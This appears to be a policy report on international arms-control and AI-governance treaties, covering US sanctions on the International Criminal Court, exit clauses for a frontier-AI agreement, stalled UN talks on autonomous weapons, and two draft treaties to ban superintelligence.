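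American pressure influenced at least one exit from the International Criminal Court (ICC). Chad's foreign minister said that a US official phoned on 23 July 2026 and asked the country to reconsider its membership. Four days later, Chad announced that it would leave. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump urged every member to quit at once, but only Naoero did so that week, according to Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC*. Its president cited the court's "increasing irrelevance". Venezuela, whose security forces the court is investigating, accused it of deepening inequalities between peoples.

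Leaving the International Criminal Court is less of an escape than leaving a weapons treaty. The Philippines left in 2019, but Duterte's trial over killings in a campaign against drugs still opened on 30 November 2026. The court's investigation in Venezuela will also continue.

A long notice period can also give a country time to change its mind. Hungary's government gave notice in June 2025, but voters replaced it the following spring and the new government decided to stay, as Dayanc (2026) reports. Under the mine ban's six-month rule, Hungary would have left before the election.

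### American sanctions on the court

Under an executive order of February 2025, the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, then judges and other officials, 13 people in all. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched a campaign to dismantle the court "brick by brick, if necessary", and on 9 October the government sanctioned the court as a whole.

Those sanctions would normally have cut the court off from American banks, companies and dollars immediately. But the Treasury issued temporary licences that allow certain payments until 7 April 2027, including salaries, rent, insurance and members' contributions, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). The US government described this as time for the members to negotiate, while Human Rights Watch calls it an ultimatum.

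The US objection to the court's jurisdiction has changed little since the Rome conference. The United States wants the court to try only citizens of member states, which would end the cases against Benjamin Netanyahu and Putin. *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that Rubio said in October the campaign against the court would continue "until Americans are threatened no longer". Trump has said the campaign is also meant to protect Netanyahu.

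The court was already in difficulty because its members had removed the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct in July 2026. The sanctions then began to disrupt its ordinary work. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended a contract with a French insurer and paid staff part of their salaries in advance. A project to give victims medical care fell more than a year behind because a partner organisation pulled out. Diplomats consider banking the most urgent problem, and one option is for the European Central Bank to handle the court's money.

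The ICC's members had to move their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). The session opened on 30 November and was due to end on 7 December.

Members disagreed about how much to concede. The Dutch campaign group The Rights Forum says the Netherlands was discussing two proposals with Washington, according to *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (Darroch, 2026). One would give heads of state and government immunity, and the other would exempt citizens of non-member states. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, did not comment on that report, but told the assembly that no solution should undermine the Rome Statute, according to ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales”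 para proteger a la CPI* (2026).

Other governments also supported the court but asked for changes. Japan criticised the sanctions and paid its 2027 contribution early, but asked for reform of the prosecutor's office (*Japan Proposes Reform of ICC Prosecutor Office*). Kenya wanted clearer limits on jurisdiction over non-members, according to Kenyan Digest's *Prime Cabinet Secretary Mudavadi Calls for ICC Reforms to Restore Global Confidence*. Diplomats quoted in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) said that nobody had made a concrete proposal to amend the statute, and that members were unlikely to accept blanket immunity for citizens of non-members. One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions.

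Going into the last day, the members' main plan was to open a dialogue with the United States. Berendsen said they intended to form a group on 7 December to do this, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hà Lan*. They had not agreed on what the group could offer.

The court's members could not legally give Washington what it wants by April. Two thirds of them would have to approve a change to the court's jurisdiction, in a vote held in December 2027 at the earliest, and seven eighths would then have to ratify it. They could agree more quickly on a statement of how they interpret the existing rules, but the judges might not follow it.

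Human rights groups want them to offer nothing, because a court that lets powerful governments choose its defendants would lose much of its purpose. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch MP, proposes opening accounts for the court at European central banks and using the EU's blocking statute, which is meant to shield European companies from foreign sanctions. Both steps seem worth trying, though a company with most of its customers in the United States might still prefer to stop doing business with the court.

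The mine ban has never provoked this kind of retaliation. The United States stayed outside the treaty, but for years it paid for more mine clearance than any other country. The obvious difference is that the court can issue warrants for Americans, while the mine ban's members claim no power over them.

### How an AI agreement might end

A country that leaves the mine ban regains a weapon of limited use, which does not make the other members much less safe. A country that left an AI agreement could put the other members in far more danger if it soon gained a lead they could not close.

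*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an agreement should end and when a member should be able to leave early. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a limit on training compute, but that some countries with weaker AI industries have not joined. It also assumes that members cannot remotely halt each other's AI development, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

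None of the earlier treaties Finke examines defines when its goal has been achieved and its restrictions should end. Most have terms for members that want to leave before then. The table gives the exit terms of the main treaties in the survey, except the nuclear ban, which no member has left.

| Treaty | Notice | Condition for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None, after a first term of about 14 years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
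| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea in 2003, though many members dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | The United States in 2002 |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | Six months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
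| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer (1987) | One year | None, after four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, on climate (2015) | One year | None, after three years | The United States, twice |

The survey does not cover the mine ban or the Rome Statute, so it misses most of the recent exits. It still shows that powerful countries leave when they badly want what a treaty forbids, as Japan did to build a larger fleet, the United States to build missile defences and North Korea to build nuclear weapons. A lack of exits does not prove that countries are complying. The Soviet Union had no need to leave the Biological Weapons Convention because it was secretly violating it.

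In the older cases, rivals usually had years to respond. Japan began building the battleship Yamato almost three years after giving notice of withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb more than three and a half years after announcing its own. An AI power could move much faster, because it would probably already have large data centres serving customers. A training run on 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the draft treaties' limit a hundredfold in 11 days. The run might not produce anything decisive, but the other members would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether it had.

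### Four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

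The idea of settling the conditions later comes from the ozone treaties. Governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem, and two years later adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke proposes applying the limits from the start and leaving only the conditions for lifting them to be settled later.

Those conditions would be hard to write. Members could wait for experts to agree that the risk had fallen, but governments and experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently. They could require a long period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and safe behaviour by restricted systems would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. A fixed end date is easier to verify, but companies would have everything ready for the day the limits ended. Humanitarian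 bans avoid this problem because they are permanent, as nobody expects more research to make a landmine safe.

Finke bases the four months on the danger that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train at the members' limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would need to be free of the limit within that time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements.

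This answers the question of how quickly a member must be able to leave when an outsider threatens to catch up, but it is less reassuring for members that want to stay when another member leaves. If the United States gave notice, China would be very unlikely to wait four months before preparing to train larger models. It would probably give notice itself within days, and the other members could then do the same.

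A longer notice period would give diplomats more time, and Hungary's reversal suggests that a year can be enough for a government to change. It would also make cheating more tempting. Finke warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and Ukraine did roughly that when it could not lawfully leave the mine ban. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. That would remove the lawful way out, but a government that believed its survival depended on AI would probably find another way out.

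Copying the bar on wartime exits into an AI treaty could encourage countries to leave during a crisis, just when they are most suspicious of each other. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, the United States and China would both know that they had to give notice well before any fighting began or remain legally bound throughout the war.

The mine ban exits also cast doubt on the idea that states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Five democracies that care about their standing left a popular treaty to regain access to a weapon of doubtful value, and the other members responded by expressing regret. Governments would expect to gain far more from advanced AI than from mines.

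### Retaliation against a coalition's ban

If a ban on dangerous AI were made without the United States and China, its members would be less likely to withdraw to regain the technology. Few would have a laboratory close to the frontier, so most could not gain a decisive lead by leaving. They might still leave for money, if an American or Chinese company offered to build a large data centre on their territory, or because a powerful government asked them to, as Chad did.

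The court's experience is therefore the more relevant warning for such a coalition. If the coalition's treaty restricted only its own members, the major powers could mostly ignore it, as they have ignored the mine ban. Trade penalties against foreign developers or warrants for their executives might make the ban effective against outsiders, but would also give the major powers a reason to retaliate.

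An inspection agency would be at least as exposed as the court. It would need banks, insurance and a lot of computing, much of it from American companies. The coalition could prepare by keeping the agency's money in members' central banks, choosing software that no outside government could cut off, and collecting contributions several years ahead. The court and its members are now trying to arrange some of these measures, with four months left on the American licences.

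## Efforts to ban autonomous weapons

No coalition has yet made an AI treaty that the major powers might retaliate against. The longest-running attempt concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners have demanded binding rules since 2013, using many of the landmine campaign's methods, and most governments now support such rules. But supporters of a treaty have so far stayed in the forum that the landmine coalition left, where a single state can block an agreement.

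### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

That forum is the CCW, which has 128 parties. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members then set up a formal group of government experts, and in 2019 they agreed on guiding principles that have no legal force. One of these is that humans remain responsible for what the weapons do.

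At the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others prevented any move towards a treaty. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what the law already required. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the talks a dead end. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* mentions the idea that willing states could make their own agreement and put pressure on the rest, as they had done with landmines, but those states continued the talks instead.

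In 2023 the members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to United Nations (2025). Supporters could read this as preparation for a treaty, and opponents as preparation for guidelines. The experts met for 30 days over three years. Meanwhile, the members argued so much about procedure that their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported.

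The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. After years of failing to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, they settled on one. They also agreed that using these weapons is lawful only if people exercise control and judgement. But Russia and the United States insisted on late changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethics, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the two delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and also removed a requirement that a person check targets AI had chosen in advance.

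The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Delegates negotiated mostly in private and finished just before 5 a.m. on Saturday. They gave the experts another two years to develop an instrument by consensus. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

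Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the legal scholar Rain Liivoja described it as a decision that nobody wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with. A consensus forum can produce little more than this when its members disagree on the main question.

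### Who wants a treaty

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session. The table combines figures from Human Rights Watch (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

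| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become stronger. In 2025 governments asked the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 they called for negotiations. The opposition has also become more powerful. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, while Israel abstained. In October 2026 Israel and the United States also voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining.

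A vote for the resolution is weaker than a commitment to a treaty. At the November conference, about 100 states supported binding rules on a short timetable. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed opening negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year.

Governments gave their reasons for starting negotiations at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not resolve what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Brazil accepted that the experts' text had serious gaps but thought it was enough to start negotiating from. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed, and its delegate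 said the time for preparatory talks was over.

Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law covers these weapons, that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Israel praised the CCW for balancing military and humanitarian concerns and insisted that the experts' text did not commit anyone to a treaty. The United States asked for several more years so that groups of specialists could work out how existing law applies. In October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

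Some governments' positions are less clear. According to the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, China is deliberately ambiguous, saying it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists France and Germany among the countries calling for binding rules, whereas Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* lists them among the opponents. The two countries' September statements may explain the discrepancy. France said a mandate to negotiate was possible but that it would work towards whatever everyone could accept, and Germany asked only for a "meaningful instrument".

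India wants any rules to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies". Stigma is exactly what campaigners hope a treaty would create.

### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

Most supporters no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. They favour a proposal, developed largely by the ICRC, that would prohibit two kinds and restrict the others.

It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee or control. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether it will hit a military target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander may not know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. If the weapon also behaves in ways nobody can anticipate, perhaps because it keeps learning after launch, the commander cannot make that judgement at all.

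The proposal would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Recognizing a tank by its appearance is easier than judging whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded may not be attacked, and a farmer may be carrying a rifle. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, warns that current systems do not understand context as a person does. Many supporters also argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, however accurately it can identify targets.

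Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. The ICRC has proposed restricting their targets to things that are military by nature, limiting how long they operate and over what area, keeping them away from civilians, and making sure a person can supervise them and switch them off. For example, a warship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Militaries have relied on such guns for decades, and a total ban would have lost their support.

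The ICRC's proposal is much like the Mine Ban Treaty. An antipersonnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because it attacks whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to attack that person. The ICRC would separate weapons that target people from weapons that target objects, much as the treaty separates antipersonnel mines from vehicle mines. This distinction would probably cause similar disputes. A drone programmed to attack trucks also kills the drivers, but its manufacturer could insist that it targets only vehicles.

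The experts' September text still combines prohibitions and restrictions, but it omits both prohibitions the ICRC proposed. Its remaining rules mostly cover weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which armies are already forbidden to use. Russia and the United States could accept these rules without giving up anything they were entitled to do.

### Why lasers were easier

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, predicted much of this in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in terms of the weapon and the arguments about it, the people involved, and the forum they chose. They concluded that the campaigners had copied earlier successes too closely and that their strategy was unlikely to work. The table compares three of their four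 cases on these points, with autonomous weapons as they stood in late 2026.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban covers | An object that a person sets off | A laser designed to blind permanently | A function that many weapons could have |
| Evidence of harm | Hospital records and amputees | Medical forecasts | Forecasts, and attacks in which the machine's role is unclear |
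| Military value | Limited | Low | High and rising |
| Major powers | Britain and France joined, the others refused | All five accepted a ban | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |
| Forum | A separate treaty | CCW | CCW so far |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem in 1986, and the ICRC brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts between 1989 and 1991. The United States was developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and by 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs. The CCW's members adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and armies do not appear to have used such weapons widely since.

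Several things made it possible to agree on a ban on blinding lasers. People could understand what permanent blindness would mean without seeing victims, and no treatment could restore a burned retina. Armies could also do without the weapon because they had many other ways to disable an enemy. Opponents with cheap lasers would threaten their own pilots and infantry, so even the strongest military power had a selfish reason to support the ban. The United States dropped its opposition only weeks before the conference.

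The negotiators also kept the ban very narrow. It forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not developing or manufacturing them. Armies kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident.

Autonomous weapons lack nearly all of these advantages. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a gun, often by changing its software, so there is no single object to ban. Armies expect it to make their weapons faster and cheaper to operate. Generals may fear an enemy's autonomous drones as much as its lasers, but they will usually conclude that the best defence is to have more autonomous drones themselves.

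Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners look beyond the CCW. They also recommended relying less on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might weaken it, and more on the argument from human dignity, which does not depend on how accurate the machines are. Finally, they suggested that a treaty should require human control over the use of force, which would be easier to define than a forbidden class of machines.

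### What has happened since 2020

Rosert and Sauer's warning about the forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has held up well. Two review conferences have ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although most of the convention's members wanted one at the second. Their warning about accuracy also looks sound, since Russia now argues that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Governments accepted a requirement of human control in September 2026, as Rosert and Sauer had hoped, but the wording is loose enough for Russia to say that each state should decide what control means.

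The wars in Libya and Ukraine have changed the argument about harm from autonomous weapons less than one might expect. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish whether a drone acting alone had killed anyone. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine then led to drone warfare on an enormous scale. Stop Killer Robots says armies have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons there, while experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons.

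Both statements could be true, because weapons can be partly autonomous. A pilot may choose a target and let software steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

Evidence like James Cobey's hospital figures from Cambodia is hard to collect for autonomous weapons. A surgeon can usually tell that a mine caused an injury, and a mine has no operator who could have chosen the victim. Ukrainian civilians have described feeling "hunted" by drones on their way to the shops, but neither the wound nor the wreckage shows whether a pilot or a program made the final choice. An investigator would need the drone's software or its flight records, which armies keep secret.

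The war has affected the argument about usefulness much more. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to build drones that need no pilot, and Ukraine has a further reason because it has far fewer soldiers to lose than Russia. Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Antena 3 reported that by November 2026 Ukraine and other European countries were expressing support for a new protocol or at least openness to one. This may show that soldiers who face these weapons also see the case for limits, but countries may also find it easier to support a protocol that Russia is certain to block.

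### Leaving the convention

Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Or they could ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. Human Rights Watch had already argued for using the Assembly in 2024.

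Either route would free them from the Russian veto and let them restore what the experts removed in September, including rules on design and development. It would also bring in more countries, because about a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW. On the last day of the November conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because non-members had been excluded from the negotiations.

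Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its parties can also call a conference on a new protocol and invite every state, so Russia could not stop negotiations from starting. Palestine proposed this in September as a fallback, and Panama expressed interest (United Nations). Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties that support negotiations, and a majority of the 128 parties is 65, so there may already be enough votes. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, as governments did with the original convention, so Russia could probably still block the result.

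The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a separate treaty, and China and India probably would too. Some countries that want binding rules might also stay out. South Africa, whose diplomat presided over the landmine negotiations in Oslo, asked in September for a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the matter could not wait indefinitely. Singapore said a treaty without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". No government appears to have offered to lead separate talks, as Canada did for landmines in 1996.

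Singapore's objection is stronger here than it was for landmines, which harm people where they are laid. A country that gives up autonomous drones protects its people from its own mistakes, but not from an enemy's drones. A coalition's treaty might be most useful for limiting trade. These weapons are fairly cheap to make, and campaigners fear they will spread to armed groups and criminals. Members could refuse to sell finished weapons and targeting software, but they would have less control over the cameras and chips, which have civilian uses.

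Supporters can eventually pursue both a strong treaty and a broad one. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted the CCW's weaker landmine protocol instead of the Mine Ban Treaty, and India told the September meeting that it had made all its existing antipersonnel mines detectable, as that protocol requires. The two agreements have coexisted for nearly three decades, and the weaker one has changed how some of the countries that refused the ban make and use mines.

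A similar arrangement could work for autonomous weapons. The seven proposing states could prepare a treaty text now that includes both of the ICRC's prohibitions, and announce that they will open it for signature if the experts fail to recommend a binding protocol in 2028. Russia probably wouldn't change its position, but governments such as France and Germany, which say they want a serious instrument but also want consensus, would have to decide which matters more to them. If the seven states simply waited until 2028, opponents would have little reason to compromise.

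### From weapons to superintelligence

Much of this argument is about how armies use a weapon. A commander can restrict an autonomous drone to one hour and one stretch of road, and the army can change those limits for the next mission. Those who fear superintelligence think the danger could arise during its development, before anyone has decided what to use it for. For them, the September amendments are a bad sign. Russia and the United States would not accept any mention of design and development, even in a nonbinding text, and a ban on superintelligence would consist mostly of rules about development.

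The proposed prohibition on unpredictable weapons comes closest to what supporters of a ban on dangerous AI want. The principle that nobody should release a machine whose effects they cannot foresee or control applies at least as well to a superintelligence as to a drone. The prohibition had broad support among the experts' delegations but was dropped in the search for consensus. The principle of human control was kept, and governments might well endorse it for advanced AI too, but they could then disagree for years about what it requires, as they have with weapons.

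The ban on blinding lasers is a more hopeful precedent for campaigners against superintelligence. The United States gave up these weapons partly because its own soldiers would have been among the victims. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so the major powers would have a stronger selfish reason to accept a ban than they have for limiting drones. The precedent is limited, however, because in 1995 the major powers hardly needed blinding lasers and could all agree on the harm they caused.

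## Proposed treaties to prohibit superintelligence

Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence first has to work out which countries must join before it would do any good. Landmine campaigners didn't face this question, because every country that cleared its mines made its own people safer. Two detailed designs for a superintelligence ban give opposite answers, with one starting with the United States and China and the other starting with middle powers and trying to bring those two in later.

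### Who has to join

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts international problems by how countries' efforts combine. For some problems, the efforts add up. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne slows global warming by about the same amount in any country, so a treaty that covers half the world's emissions can still do a lot of good. For others, the result depends on the weakest link, the country that does the least. Health workers had to eliminate smallpox everywhere, because while the virus circulated in one country, it could spread back to all the others.

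If the people who fear superintelligence are right, it looks more like smallpox. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, argues that a single reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out every member's sacrifices. An agreement that only some countries joined could even make things worse, because the most careful developers would stop while others continued. Some of their researchers might then move to countries where the work was still legal.

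A made-up example shows how much depends on which states join. Suppose ten states could build dangerous AI. The two leading states each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the other eight have a 1 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is 0.9² × 0.99⁸, or about 74.7 per cent, so the total risk is about 25.3 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if the states run the same risks every year for ten years.

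| Who joins the ban | Risk of catastrophe | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25.3% | 94.6% |
| Only the eight smaller states | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| Only one leading state | 17.0% | 84.4% |
| Only the two leading states | 7.7% | 55.2% |
| Everyone except one leading state | 10.0% | 65.1% |
| Everyone except one smaller state | 1.0% | 9.6% |

In the middle column, states' efforts still add up to some extent. The eight smaller states can remove a quarter of the risk by themselves, while the two leading states can remove about 70 per cent. Over ten years the problem becomes more like smallpox, because even with both leading states inside the ban, the small risks from the other eight add up to more than a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The main benefit of an agreement between the leaders would therefore be more time to bring in everyone else.

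The assumption that the risks are independent is doubtful, however. Developers in different countries use similar training methods, so they may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that these methods have a fatal flaw that both leading states would run into. Their combined risk is then 10 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the risks were independent. But persuading only one of them to stop would not reduce the risk, because the other would still run into the flaw.

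The treaty could also change the risk from states that stay outside it. If the two leaders stopped and their researchers moved to the other eight states, tripling the risk from each, the total risk would be 21.6 per cent instead of 7.7. But some smaller states make equipment that the leaders need, and by withholding it, the eight might reduce the risk from the leaders without their consent. They would have to cut each leader's risk from 10 per cent to about 3.9 per cent to lower the total as much as the two leaders could by joining.

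### The draft led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around the two leading states. Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. They would have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into declared sites. After that, they would update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

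An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and amend the treaty. Other countries in the treaty could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Even a medium-sized training run in India would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

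This is very different from the Mine Ban Treaty, whose members each have one vote. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies, and that a treaty can be adapted faster if few governments have to agree. Both points are fair, but a government with no AI industry might reasonably ask why it should accept permanent supervision by the two countries that created the danger.

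The consensus rule also weakens inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the whole council had agreed to the inspection. The United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, so in practice each would rely heavily on its intelligence agencies to watch the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it.

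Scher and colleagues model the preamble of their proposed agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and adapt its challenge inspections and dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused member would have five days to explain itself, instead of the Convention's ten. For the limits on research, they cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. They also cite a centre that governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, since a halt would leave many AI researchers unemployed. Taiwan could follow the agreement without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

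Members would normally refuse to sell advanced chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, so those countries would find both hard to get. Members could buy chips from each other fairly easily, but would need the council's consent to buy the machines. Chips go out of date in a few years, whereas a country that joined, built a chip factory and then left could go on making new ones for many years. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from nonmembers. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

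The agreement would come in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two countries would then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The last stage would be the safe introduction of superintelligence, perhaps decades later, whereas the landmine and nuclear bans are meant to be permanent.

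The draft agreement assumes that the United States and China want one. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to want it. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, but the draft gives other countries no way to bring that about.

### The middle-power agreement

The other design is meant to supply that missing pressure. Its drafters argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop it on their own. Each could ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence afterwards, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". But even a loyal ally would have little say over whether the superpower kept its AI under control, so the drafters conclude that most middle powers share an interest in preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

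The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing without taking on its burdens or antagonising a superpower. On 2024 figures, the European Union and India together would meet both thresholds, with about 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of people. Without India, the population threshold would be much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have well over a quarter of the world's output but only about 9 per cent of its people.

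Members would accept checks like those in Scher and colleagues' draft. They would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for these trade limits.

Penalties would then rise as a country outside the checks pursued more dangerous research. Members would begin with stricter export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the penalty for each kind of research in advance, so a superpower would know what to expect. Because all the members would act together, its retaliation would be spread across the group.

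The drafters hope that membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might join to hurt its rival by leaving it almost alone outside the treaty. But the first superpower to join would have to stop its own development while the other was still free to continue, so it would need to be quite confident that the coalition could stop the holdout quickly.

The early steps look fairly credible. The Netherlands alone could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips, though the American government also has influence over that trade. The later steps look much less credible, because the United States and China are the European Union's two largest trading partners, and isolating both would do the EU enormous damage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that middle powers' dependence on American and Chinese AI could extend to their economies,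 politics and security, which would make those steps even harder.

A superpower could also threaten or reward members one at a time. The drafters acknowledge this weakness and suggest that heavy penalties for leaving might help. Chad left the International Criminal Court four days after a phone call from an American official, which shows how quickly such pressure can work on a vulnerable government. Larger economies would be harder to pressure, although they would have more trade to lose.

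Early on, trade limits might persuade a superpower that it would lose less by joining the treaty than by staying out. But if its leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away and would bring them lasting dominance, they might accept severe economic losses to build it.

### How the ozone treaty brought in outsiders

The closest model for the middle-power agreement's trade rules is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987. From 1990, its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to those countries. They also stopped importing goods from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty was exempt if it showed that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

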